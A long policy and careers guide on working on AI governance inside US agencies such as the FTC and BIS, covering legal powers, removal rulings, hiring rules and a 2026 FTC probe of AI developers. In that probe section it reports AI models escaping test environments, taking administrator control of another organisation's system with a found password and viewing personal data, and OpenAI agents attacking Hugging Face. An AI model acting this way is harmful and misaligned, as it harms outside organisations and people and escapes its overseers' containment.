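# Working on AI governance inside existing US regulatory agencies

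## What US agencies can do about AI, who directs them and how they hire

AI governance means deciding which rules apply to artificial intelligence and getting companies and governments to follow them. In the United States, much of this work falls to federal agencies that regulate an industry or a kind of conduct under laws that mostly predate modern AI. The country has no single AI regulator, so a company that sells a chatbot, a credit-scoring model or an advanced chip answers to the agency that already covers advertising, lending or exports, respectively. These agencies employ lawyers, engineers, economists and investigators.

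Congress and the White House are the more obvious places to shape AI policy. Only Congress can pass binding national laws, but stand-alone bills rarely get through, as the careers organisation 80,000 Hours notes in *The US AI policy landscape*. The White House can act within days, but it has only about 2,000 staff, and they see little of how a policy works in practice. Agency staff interpret the law, write the detailed rules and decide which companies to investigate, and much of a policy's effect depends on how well they do this. But they have to work with entrenched procedures, a cautious culture and priorities set by other people.

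### From statute to agency power

An agency has only the powers that Congress gives it by statute, and those it already holds are called its existing authorities. Statutes are often worded broadly. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, for example, bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", a phrase that Congress added in 1938 and that neither mentions software nor exempts it. The agency decides which conduct to pursue under that phrase, and courts decide whether it has read the phrase correctly. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading just because a statute is ambiguous, so applying an old law to a new technology is legally riskier than it was.

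Agencies use their legal powers through five main tools. One is rulemaking, which turns a statute into binding regulations, usually after public comment. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used it in 2024 to ban fake consumer reviews, including AI-written ones. Sometimes an agency can issue an interim final rule without proposing it first, and take comments afterwards.

An enforcement action is a case against a particular company or person for breaking the law. For example, the FTC has pursued companies for deceptive claims about "AI-powered" products. Many cases end in a consent order, a settlement that sets out what the company must or must not do and that the agency can enforce.

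An agency can compel companies to supply the facts it needs to bring a case. One way is a civil investigative demand, which is a civil subpoena for documents, answers or testimony. The FTC can also run a Section 6(b) study, which compels companies to supply information about an industry without accusing them of anything. In September 2025 it used this power to order seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children.

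Under licensing, the law bars an activity until the agency permits it. For example, a US company needs an export licence to ship the most advanced AI chips to China. Guidance, the weakest tool, is an agency's explanation of how it interprets the law. In February 2023, FTC staff published guidance warning advertisers not to exaggerate what their AI products can do. Agencies can issue guidance quickly, but their next leaders can withdraw it just as quickly.

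Four agencies matter most here. The FTC enforces consumer protection and competition law across most of the economy. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) covers consumer finance, including mortgages, credit cards and other loans. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates telephone, radio, television, satellite and cable communications, including robocalls that use cloned voices. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls, the rules on which goods, software and technology may go to which foreign buyers, and for what use. Regulators of medicines, vehicles and securities have similar powers over AI in their own fields.

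### Who directs an agency

Congress sets an agency's mission and budget by law. The president chooses its leaders and directs it through them and through executive orders. The president used to have much tighter control over some types of agency than others.

BIS is a bureau inside a cabinet department, the Department of Commerce. The under secretary who runs it reports to the Secretary, and the president can dismiss either at any time. When the White House changes policy, the change therefore reaches BIS staff through the ordinary chain of command.

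The FTC and FCC are independent agencies, which Congress meant to shield from direct presidential control. Each has five seats for commissioners, who serve fixed terms and decide by vote. No more than three may belong to the same party. Congress also allowed FTC commissioners to be removed only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The FCC's statute has no such clause, though lawyers long treated its commissioners as protected. The CFPB has a single director, whom the president has been able to dismiss at will since a 2020 Supreme Court ruling, and it is funded by the Federal Reserve rather than by an annual vote in Congress.

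President Trump tested the FTC's removal clause in March 2025 by firing Rebecca Slaughter, one of the commissioners. Slaughter was given none of the three statutory reasons and was told only that her staying on would not fit the administration's priorities, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). A district court ordered her reinstatement. It had a directly applicable precedent in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, the 1935 case in which the Supreme Court upheld the same clause for the same agency.

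On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court reasoned that the Constitution gives "the executive power" to one president, so the president must be free to remove any officer at the head of an agency who exercises it. The Court found that the FTC exercises this power because it issues binding regulations, decides cases in-house and sues in federal court. A regulator would need more or less the same powers against an AI company, so the president can probably now fire the members of a commission strong enough to matter for AI.

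The ruling formally covers only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service thinks the president can now likely remove members of dozens of similar commissions at will too. The Federal Reserve is an exception. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court upheld its governors' protection from removal, citing a "distinct historical tradition". Justice Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, asked why only monetary policy should get that treatment. She also asked what would happen to lower officials and civil servants who exercise some executive power, a question the majority did not answer.

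Congress could still respond by taking powers back from the commissions, though Justice Gorsuch pointed out that a president would likely veto any law that shrank presidential power. It could also require a quorum or a supermajority vote before the commissions act, so that a president who removed the other party's commissioners would also stall the agency.

The commissions still have their statutes, procedures and votes, but a commissioner who defies the White House can no longer be sure of staying in office. Even before the ruling, a February 2025 executive order required independent agencies to submit significant draft rules for White House review. BIS and the FTC no longer differ much in political insulation, so the subject matter and the work are better reasons for choosing between them.

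### Posts, pay and getting in

About 4,000 federal officials are political appointees, chosen by the president or the president's team, and they normally leave when the president does. More than two million others are career civil servants, by Bloomberg Government's count in *Trump Tightens Grip on Federal Workers Even in Scaled-Back Form*. They are hired on merit and normally stay when the administration changes. Appointees hold most of the top jobs, but nearly everyone who drafts rules, reads companies' documents or reviews licence applications is career staff.

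Career posts are either in the competitive service, which has standard procedures for announcing jobs and ranking applicants, or in the excepted service, where agencies can use their own. Attorney posts are always excepted, according to the Department of Commerce's staffing rules, so a lawyer and an engineer may be hired into the same office through different procedures. Citizenship is almost always required. Agencies can appoint non-citizens to some excepted posts when they find no qualified citizen, but non-citizens can't count on this.

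Most agencies pay on the General Schedule, which runs from GS-1 to GS-15, but the CFPB has its own, more generous scale. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Engineer Job in Washington, DC* (2026) lists a grade 13 post for an experienced specialist at $121,785 to $197,200, open to US citizens and nationals. Applications were open for only one week, from 23 February to 2 March 2026.

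Agency hiring can be slow even when the application window is short. 80,000 Hours describes the process as opaque, with strict formatting requirements and waits that can last months. Jobs that touch defence, intelligence or foreign policy often need a security clearance as well. Clearance can take from a few months to more than a year for White House posts, and past drug use or certain foreign ties can make it harder to get. Direct-hire authority speeds up hiring, though not the clearance, by letting an agency with a shortage of candidates or a critical need skip the usual rating and ranking of applicants. The letters "DHA" in the BIS vacancy number suggest that the bureau was using it.

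The administration has also changed the rules for hiring and probation. Trump froze most civilian hiring on 20 January 2025, then in October 2025 replaced the freeze with committees of senior officials who must approve new hires at each agency. Under an April 2025 order, new employees no longer stay on automatically after probation, the first year or two of a federal job. They must leave unless the agency certifies that keeping them serves the public interest.

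Fellowships avoid much of this. The best known for AI is the Horizon Fellowship, which trains people part-time and remotely for ten weeks, then pays them for one or two years in a full-time policy job. A Rutgers notice for the programme lists salaries of $78,000 to more than $190,000 and past placements at the White House, the Department of War, the Department of Commerce, Congress and think tanks. Commerce contains both BIS and the government's AI testing centre, so a placement there may not involve export controls. According to the Horizon Institute for Public Service's job advert *Senior Program Associate*, more than 80 fellows had taken up posts since 2022, and the organisation planned to place another 35 in 2026.

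Horizon's junior fellows, such as recent graduates, can go only to think tanks, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). A new senior level is for people who typically have twelve or more years of experience. Horizon also runs an AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which Opportunity Desk describes as a route into executive branch offices for people who can contribute immediately, including former government staff. The government runs its own program for technologists, the Presidential Innovation Fellows. The 2026 cohort placed 17 fellows in 10 agencies for a year, including the Department of Energy and the federal cybersecurity agency, according to Nextgov's *GSA announces latest cohort of Presidential Innovation Fellows* (2026).

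### Job protection since 2025

Career posts traditionally offered security in return for lower pay than the private sector. Once past probation, an employee could expect notice, reasons and a right of appeal before dismissal. Two things have weakened that bargain since January 2025.

Federal science agencies lost nearly 118,000 employees between September 2024 and February 2026, according to a Partnership for Public Service estimate reported by AIP, the physics institute. Newcomers were the easiest to remove. A court found that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel agency, had wrongfully fired 25,000 probationary workers in early 2025. The government was still appealing that finding in August 2026, according to Law360's *25K Workers 'Out Of Luck'*.

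The other is a new job category, Schedule Policy/Career, for career posts that influence policy. It began as "Schedule F" in 2020, and President Biden revoked it in 2021 (Congressional Research Service, *Schedule Policy/Career*, 2026). Trump revived it on the first day of his second term. OPM's final rule (2026) took effect on 9 March 2026, and an executive order on 3 June moved the first posts into the category (White House, *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service*, 2026). Agencies must still fill these posts on merit and without regard to party, but the people in them lose the procedures that normally protect federal employees from dismissal. The order justifies this on the grounds that the procedures protect bad work, since barely two-fifths of federal supervisors believe they could remove a subordinate for serious misconduct.

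In *Executive Order Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service*, OPM's director, Kupor (2026), told agencies to treat the affected staff as reclassified from the date of the order and to notify them within seven days. Staff cannot appeal the reclassification, according to FEDagent's *Federal Workforce Shift Begins as 8,000 Positions Move into Schedule Policy/Career*. OPM says that managers must still have a reason connected with performance, conduct or the mission before they dismiss anyone, though a connection with the mission could cover many reasons.

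The law professor Bednar (2026) reviewed the order's 229-page appendix in *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career*. The appendix covers about 8,000 employees in more than 4,800 positions, far below the 50,000 the administration first estimated, and 97 per cent of the positions are at GS-15 or above. Many of the employees manage budgets, personnel and procurement and make little policy in any ordinary sense. A senior official said there were no plans to add more. Bednar doubts this and suspects that the administration picked a first batch it could defend in court.

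The White House order's list includes AI regulators. At BIS it covers twelve position descriptions for export policy analysts, from ordinary to supervisory, along with the director of technology. At the FCC it covers 98 for supervisory attorneys. These figures are not headcounts, because several people can share one position description and others with the same title may be unaffected. Judging by the list, a new engineer at grade 13 will probably keep the old protections but may lose them on promotion to a policymaking job. OPM's *Hiring Procedures for Positions in Schedule Policy/Career* rules out direct-hire authority for those jobs but lets agencies design a hiring process that is about as fast.

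Unions and advocacy groups have sued. One challenge, Protect Democracy's *Amended Complaint* (2026), argues that the schedule strips career staff of protections that Congress made mandatory. Bednar also finds the constitutional case respectable, since the government is taking away tenure without notice or a hearing, but expects the Supreme Court to be less receptive.

The administration has also fired some career staff without using the schedule, arguing that Article II of the Constitution lets the president do so regardless of civil service laws. In October 2026 Jesse Furman, a federal judge in New York, rejected that argument. *Judge* (Wagner, 2026) quotes the warning that it would "unsettle the very equilibrium of this nation's constitutional system". Another court has since let a fired immigration judge's similar case go ahead (Wagner, 2026, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration's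 Article II firing of immigration judge*, 4 December). Higher courts have yet to settle the question, and the government can cite *Slaughter* in support of its argument.

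## The argument for using existing law, and who recommends agency work

The case for joining a regulator depends on the view that agencies can already do a good deal about AI under existing law, so the people inside them matter whether or not Congress acts.

1. Laws written in general terms cover AI products just as they cover other products.
2. Agencies can apply those laws before Congress passes anything about AI.
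3. AI is already harming people, so waiting has a cost.
4. Skilled staff at the agencies therefore have real influence over how companies build and use AI.

The claim about general laws is the safest of these. In April 2023 FTC chair Lina Khan and officials from the CFPB, the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which polices job discrimination, promised in a joint statement to enforce their laws against automated systems. "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books," Khan said. EPIC's *Key U.S. Enforcement Agencies Commit to Enforcement of Existing Laws* (2023) notes that the four agencies defined "automated systems" broadly, to include any software that helps complete tasks or make decisions, so a company gains little by arguing that its product isn't AI. In April 2024 ten agencies signed an expanded version, and the new signatories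 included the departments for housing, education and labor. Both statements were pledges and gave the agencies no new powers.

Republicans have accepted much of this too. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted as a commissioner to penalise DoNotPay, a company that advertised a "robot lawyer" as comparable to a human one. But Ferguson dissented when the FTC referred a complaint against Snap, the owner of Snapchat, to the Justice Department. The complaint is not public. Three states sued Snap at around the same time for calling its chatbot safe when it allegedly advised children on hiding drugs from their parents. Ferguson thought the FTC's complaint misread Section 5 and violated the First Amendment. So the two parties agree that a company may not lie about what its AI can do, but they agree much less about when a chatbot's answers break the law.

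Congress has left agencies plenty of room to act first. The Senate majority leader's eight closed-door forums on AI in 2023 led to a white paper in May 2024 but no comprehensive law. Congress has not stopped states from passing their own AI laws either. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on enforcing them.

The most systematic attempt to list what agencies could do in the meantime is *How Agencies Can Deploy Existing Statutory Authorities To Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2024 by the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, and the regulatory policy group Governing for Impact. In it, Dobbs-Allsopp, Shaw and colleagues made more than 80 recommendations to the White House, the Labor and Education departments, housing regulators and nine financial bodies, including the CFPB. They left out the FTC and most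 of Commerce, partly because both were already making progress. They said they had not analysed the litigation risk of each proposal and that some might not be worth pursuing.

In 2020 the first Trump administration told regulators to list the statutes that let them regulate AI, and only the Department of Health and Human Services answered in detail. Among other proposals, Dobbs-Allsopp and colleagues urged the rest to reply. The agencies' poor response is some of the better evidence that skilled staff could make a difference, since an agency that hasn't worked out its own powers is unlikely to use them well. It may also mean that the agencies' leaders didn't care, which a new hire can't fix.

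Little of this programme survived the change of president. Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the framework for the recommendations, on the first day of his second term. In April 2025 he also told agencies to give low priority to cases based on disparate impact, the doctrine that a seemingly neutral practice can be illegal because it harms one group more than others. Much of the law on algorithmic discrimination relies on that doctrine. The underlying statutes remain in force, and the Center for American Progress is still pressing for their use. Its *5 Ways the FTC Can Protect Americans From AI-Fueled Surveillance Pricing* proposes, among other measures, limits on how businesses use personal data to set prices, arguing that disclosure alone would not be enough.

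### Why advocates choose different agencies

Groups that work on discrimination, privacy and corporate power favor using existing law because it already covers many of the harms they complain about. When a screening algorithm rejects a tenant, the tenant loses a home, and housing law has covered that kind of loss for decades. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington research and litigation group, has for years filed complaints and comments asking agencies to apply existing law to algorithmic harm.

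EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) show how the argument works under Section 5. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and the benefits don't outweigh it. EPIC argues that a biased screening tool meets all three conditions. The applicant loses a job or an apartment, usually has no say in which software the employer or landlord uses, and gets no benefit that justifies the loss. EPIC's main precedent is the FTC's case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which used facial recognition on its customers without properly testing its accuracy. The FTC found substantial injury to consumers, especially Black, Asian, Latino and women consumers. The case settled, so it shows what an agency can get a company to accept but leaves open how a court would rule on the general theory.

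The AI Now Institute, a New York research group, is interested in the same agencies because it is concerned about the power of large technology companies, which the FTC's competition powers already cover. AI Now's co-founder Meredith Whittaker and its later directors, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, all advised the FTC on AI under Khan. That is a striking record for a small institute, but they joined under a chair who already shared their views. In 2023 AI Now, EPIC and the campaign group Accountable Tech proposed a "zero trust" approach to AI companies that began with vigorous enforcement of existing laws. AI Now called for a zero-trust agenda again in its 2025 annual report, along with worker organising.

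By 2026 EPIC was focusing much of its work on the states. It counts around 1,400 AI bills introduced in state legislatures in 2026, after more than 1,200 in 2025, and more than half of states have enacted an AI law. EPIC still reads Section 5 broadly, but it now also works to defend state laws from the FTC.

Advice aimed at catastrophic risk starts from different harms: AI-assisted weapons, conflict between great powers, or humans losing control of AI systems. 80,000 Hours tells readers to choose the most important problem first, then look for the institution with the right powers to address it. Its best guess at those institutions is the White House, federal agencies, Congress, state governments, and think tanks and advocacy groups. It mentions the FTC as an agency with real powers over technology companies, but its conclusion singles out the departments of Commerce and Defense.

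Commerce appeals partly because, through BIS, it can restrict who gets advanced chips, a main input to the most capable models. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tests models for dangerous capabilities, including loss of control. The FTC has less obvious tools for these problems, and its competition powers could even make them harder to address. AI companies have asked for exemptions from antitrust law so that they can agree on limits to AI development. Ferguson has questioned their sincerity, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Someone worried about an AI race might therefore have good reason to work on competition policy, even though career advice on catastrophic risk seldom recommends it.

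The two camps favor different agencies, but both think the executive branch will make many of the important decisions while Congress is deadlocked, and both still want new legislation. They also see a shortage of people who understand the technology, so an engineer who can explain to lawyers how a model works would be useful to either camp. 80,000 Hours' *Many AI policy careers won't matter* says technical expertise counts for more in agencies and think tanks than in most congressional jobs, and recommends gaining experience with tools such as export controls before a crisis makes them urgent.

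### Objections to relying on old statutes

Some critics accept that existing law applies to AI but worry that agencies will apply it unevenly. Hodan Omaar, an analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, responded to the 2023 joint statement through ITIF, a technology policy think tank. Omaar agreed that AI needs no new discrimination laws but wanted agencies to treat human and automated decisions alike. For example, many campaigners want to ban software that predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date. Banning it would leave in place a bail system in which freedom depends on money, which is unfair even without AI.

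This is a good argument against a double standard in the law, but a weaker one for deciding where to send investigators. One vendor's model can screen applicants for thousands of landlords, so a case about that model may correct far more decisions than a case against one prejudiced landlord. Agencies also have much more experience questioning human decision-makers than testing software. Under a fair policy, agencies would hold people and software to the same standard and hire the specialists needed to check the software.

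A more serious problem is that enforcement usually comes after the harm. That may be tolerable for a misleading advertisement, where a company can repay its customers, but it is useless for a catastrophe. Section 5 allows some earlier action, because the injury only has to be likely, and courts have accepted a "significant risk of concrete harm". The FTC could also bring a deception case before anyone was hurt if a developer advertised a model as safe while its own tests showed otherwise.

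Neither theory gives the FTC a general power to inspect a model and approve its release. Deception cases need a misleading claim or omission, and unfairness cases need an injury to consumers. EPIC cites a July 2026 report that OpenAI's models had attacked the online library Hugging Face. Consumer law fits that incident awkwardly because the victim was another organisation, which had not relied on any promise about the product. For readers worried about AI takeover, 80,000 Hours suggests compulsory safety evaluations before deployment, but an agency would probably need a new statute to impose them across the industry. Licensing is the existing tool that works in advance, but the licences BIS issues govern exports, not whether an American company may release a model at home.

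Ambitious readings of old statutes have also been harder to defend in court since *Loper Bright* ended judges' deference to agencies. Dobbs-Allsopp and colleagues, writing just before the ruling, expected something like it and argued that agencies would then need to ground each proposal more carefully in the text of a statute. That would help, but only where Congress has granted the power in the first place.

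*Loper Bright* threatens regulations that stretch an old statutory phrase to cover a new technology. It should be much less of a threat to routine cases about false claims, which depend mainly on facts and settled law. The Supreme Court also said that judges must respect a statute that expressly leaves a decision to an agency's discretion. An applicant who wants their work to survive a lawsuit has reason to ask which statute an office relies on and how far the office is stretching it.

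### How the FTC's new leaders used Section 5

Advocates of using existing law mostly made their case while officials they trusted ran the agencies. In July 2026, the FTC proposed using the same broad legal language against the kind of measure many of them support.

In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump gave the FTC 90 days to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The FTC (2026) announced a proposed policy statement by a vote of 2–0 on 1 July 2026, almost four months late, so even a guidance document can be slow.

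The FTC reasons that AI companies sell their systems as accurate, helpful tools, so customers expect objective answers. On this view, a company that secretly steers a model towards an ideological goal misleads its customers, which is deceptive under Section 5. The agency attributes ordinary errors, or "hallucinations", to technical limits and does not regard them as deceptive in themselves, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026).

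The FTC also argues that a company might distort its model's answers to avoid liability under Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, and that this could deceive consumers even if the company was only trying to obey state law. Federal law would override the state law where the two conflict. The summary of the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) adds that a company may be able to avoid deception by stating clearly that its model has other priorities.

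That option undermines the claim about state law. Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, points out that a company could comply with Colorado's law, disclose that it had done so, and satisfy both governments. The FTC would have to argue instead that the state law obstructs Congress's purposes, a doctrine Ferguson called "incoherent" when he was Virginia's solicitor general. Moriarty, a former adviser to Khan, also notes that Colorado had already repealed and replaced the version of the law that Trump's order attacked. After *Loper Bright*, judges would not have to defer to the FTC's reading of Section 5.

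The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, wants the FTC to withdraw the statement. Noble and Tsukayama (2026) give three reasons in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*. First, the FTC would be judging which answers are accurate, and the First Amendment bars the government from acting as "the arbiter of truth". Second, Congress never gave the FTC power to override these state laws. Third, the standard is so vague that companies would censor their models to match the administration's views. The FTC concedes that the line for bias "may be difficult to draw".

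The FTC has a partial answer to the speech objection. On Moriarty's reading, it is policing claims about a chatbot and would leave a company free to sell an openly partisan one. But the FTC infers a promise of neutrality when companies market AI as a general problem-solver, which leaves very few of them outside its reach. The agency was more cautious in 2004, when it refused to treat Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" as false advertising, as Keith Fentonmiller recalls in Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026). Its chairman said then that judging news content was up to the American people.

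Groups with differing politics opposed the FTC's statement. The libertarian Cato Institute shares the FTC's concern that state laws restrict speech but urges restraint in using Section 5. The International Center for Law & Economics finds the statement's discussion of state law so brief that it could mislead courts and companies. Winters and Peterson-Cassin (2026), of the Consumer Federation of America, want the FTC to drop the statement and spend its resources on AI companies that make false claims or break privacy promises. EFF also wants the FTC to pursue genuine deception, so even the harshest critics want the agency to keep its powers.

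The comment period for the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) closed on 31 July. The Federal Register still listed the statement as a proposal at the end of August, and the FTC does not appear to have issued a final version since.

A later commission could withdraw even a final statement, or keep the theory but apply it to different targets. Moriarty suggests that users also expect a chatbot to use their personal data only for the purpose they shared it for, and to recommend products in their interest rather than an advertiser's. If the FTC can infer a promise of political neutrality, it can infer those promises too. Both kinds of case would need staff who can find out how a company steered its model and compare that with what it told customers.

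## Enforcement at the FTC, CFPB and FCC, and the staff who do it

The FTC brings most of its AI consumer cases under Section 5, which bans deception and unfairness. Staff can allege either or both, but the two tests require different evidence.

Under a policy the FTC adopted in 1983, a claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that anyone lost money.

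EPIC evaluates screening tools under the unfairness test that Congress wrote into the statute in 1994. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. The injury usually involves money, health or safety, and a small loss can count as substantial if enough people suffer it.

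If a company advertises a chatbot as safe for teenagers, a deception case starts with the advertisement and the company's own test results. An unfairness case needs evidence of how the chatbot hurt teenagers, whether they or their parents could have prevented the harm, and what a safer design would have cost.

### How a case moves through the FTC

A case can start with consumer complaints, a news story or a tip from a competitor. Attorneys decide whether to investigate, and they work out a legal theory. Sorting leads is a large job, since the FTC received more than 2.6 million complaints about unwanted calls in fiscal 2025, according to its *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026). The agency also built a separate complaint site for the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which since May 2026 has required platforms to remove non-consensual sexual images, including AI fakes, within 48 hours of a victim's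 request.

The FTC compels evidence through civil investigative demands. The commissioners authorise an investigation, and one of them signs each demand. Technologists help attorneys write the demands. A lawyer might ask an AI company for all its "safety documents" and get a million pages without the test logs, while an engineer would know which logs to ask for. The company can ask the commission to narrow the demand. If it still refuses to comply, the FTC has to go to court.

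Investigators collect evidence from outside the company, for example by buying the product, saving web pages and interviewing customers. Attorneys question executives under oath. Economists estimate what consumers lost and, in an unfairness case, assess whether the practice's benefits outweighed the loss. According to the FTC's careers page, FTC attorneys typically lead cases sooner than they would at a private firm.

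Staff then recommend closing the matter, settling or suing, and the commissioners vote on any complaint. The FTC's *Organization Chart* (2025) lists two commissioners, Ferguson and Mark Meador, both Republicans. There is no Democratic commissioner to see the staff's evidence or publish a dissent.

The law firm newsletter *Wiley Consumer Protection Download* (2026) describes a typical fortnight in October. The FTC filed a complaint and an agreed order against a car dealership group, joined Utah and Nevada in suing a contact lens retailer, and sent warning letters to 24 health care companies. These matters all concerned prices, and a new consumer protection lawyer can expect plenty of similar work alongside any AI cases.

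The FTC's remedies are weaker than its investigative powers. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the agency couldn't use its usual route through the federal courts to win money for consumers under Section 5, and the FTC is still asking Congress to restore that power. A first violation of Section 5 usually brings no fine. Consent orders matter because a company that breaks one can be fined more than $50,000 per violation.

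The order also has to be specific. In 2018 an appeals court threw out an FTC order requiring LabMD, a medical laboratory, to maintain "reasonable" data security, because the order didn't say clearly enough what the company had to do. An order to test AI models "safely" would have the same weakness. Technologists can help replace that wording with steps that a court can enforce, such as cutting off internet access and checking the connection before each test.

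Even a final order may not last. In September 2024 the FTC accused Rytr, an AI writing service, of helping people deceive consumers, because one feature turned a few words from a user into a product review with invented details. The vote was 3–2. Ferguson dissented, arguing that a tool isn't illegal merely because someone might use it for fraud. The final order that December barred Rytr from selling any service that generates reviews.

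President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the FTC to review earlier orders that burdened AI innovation. In December 2025 the commission set aside the Rytr order, finding that the original complaint hadn't alleged a violation of Section 5. It didn't need a judge's approval because it had issued the order itself. A federal court order is harder to undo, so staff who want a result to last after the agency's leaders change have some reason to prefer one, though the commissioners decide which kind to seek.

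### The 2026 investigation of AI developers

The FTC's largest AI investigation began in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. An FTC official confirmed the investigation on 30 September. In Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), the official said that Ferguson was already concerned about AI companies before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and that the attack made the matter more urgent.

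On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands of more than 50 pages each. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that they ask for documents on security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It does not appear to have filed a case against either company since.

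Anthropic described some of the relevant facts in its IPO filing. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports that four Anthropic models got out of their test environments and into real computer systems, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. An error had left the tests connected to the internet. One model found a stored password, took administrator control of another organisation's system, changed settings and viewed one person's personal data.

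To show that any of this was deceptive, the FTC would need a claim to customers that the facts contradict, such as a statement that the company tests its models in isolation. Since intent doesn't matter, an honest belief that the internet was switched off would be no defence. But the claim would have to be material. A bank choosing an AI supplier may care how the supplier contains unreleased models, while someone asking a chatbot for recipes probably doesn't. The request for marketing materials suggests staff are looking for such a claim. Anthropic says it notified everyone affected, which would make it harder to argue that it hid the incident from them.

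Unfairness fits part of the incident better. The person whose data the model viewed could not have avoided it, and leaving internet access on by mistake benefited nobody. Substantial injury is harder to show, because briefly viewing one person's data is a small harm. The FTC could argue that a model with administrator control was likely to cause a much larger one. To prove that, staff would need to know whose records the system held, which of those records the model could reach, and what it tried to do. An engineer would have to work much of this out from the logs.

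A useful precedent is the FTC's data security case against the hotel company Wyndham. In 2015 an appeals court let the FTC bring an unfairness claim over weak security that had allegedly let hackers steal guests' card details. But the victims were Wyndham's own customers, and the FTC alleged more than $10 million in fraud. A case over Hugging Face would need similar evidence of harm to the site's users, not only to the company that runs it.

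Ferguson has suggested that developers who instruct AI agents in cybersecurity tests should be liable for any harm if those tests end in hacks. That is broader than either Section 5 standard and sounds more like negligence or computer crime law, which the FTC doesn't enforce.

The investigation also covers METR, a research group that measures what AI models can do (Capelouto and Gold, 2026, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*). Section 5 generally doesn't apply to genuine non-profits, so METR would be an odd target for a lawsuit. But the FTC can demand evidence from anyone who may have it, and an outside evaluator might know how a company's private test results compare with its public claims.

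#### Whether the FTC is singling out Anthropic

Anthropic told investors that its views on AI safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action", including enforcement that similar rivals might not face, according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). The company is already fighting the Pentagon in court over its designation as a supply chain risk, and Trump mocked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, online in September. The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on the day the filing became public. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) said the administration's focus on the company appeared to confirm its warning.

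The evidence for this is still thin. OpenAI received a document demand of about the same length on the same day. An FTC spokesperson said people at other AI companies had also received demands to testify, without naming them, and the agency plans to send more. Anthropic's incidents are also real and would interest any consumer regulator. Stronger evidence would be the FTC settling cheaply with one developer and pursuing another over similar facts.

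The arrangement still invites suspicion, because Ferguson runs the investigation while co-chairing the president's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and since *Trump v. Slaughter* the president can remove any commissioner who objects. Career staff can insist on good evidence against each company, but they don't choose which companies to investigate.

### FTC technologists and current vacancies

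The FTC announced its Office of Technology in February 2023, under Khan. Its first head, Stephanie Nguyen, said in Popular Science's *The FTC is trying to get more tech-savvy* that technology was changing too fast for the agency to handle "case-by-case" and that it needed more staff.

*We're hiring*, an FTC job posting from that period, says technologists helped write demands for data, analyse the responses, develop case theories and design remedies. They could serve as expert witnesses or find outside ones, and they briefed Congress and worked on industry studies. Applicants needed at least a year of specialised experience in software engineering, design, product management or technology research. The FTC also wanted people who could explain technical matters to non-specialists. The job paid up to $191,900, but appointments lasted two years, could be extended to four at most, and gave no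 right to a permanent job.

The FTC's Office of Technology still exists in some form, and the agency's December 2025 chart shows it under an acting head, Ian Mason. In its April 2026 testimony, the agency credited four components with its consumer protection and competition work, and the office was not among them. In September, Yang Chen (2026), of the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, relayed a New York Post report that the FTC had dismissed some of the technical staff hired under Khan and that the office was recruiting for the AI investigation. An engineer who joins now could work on the agency's most important AI case, but might have little to do if the chair loses interest in it.

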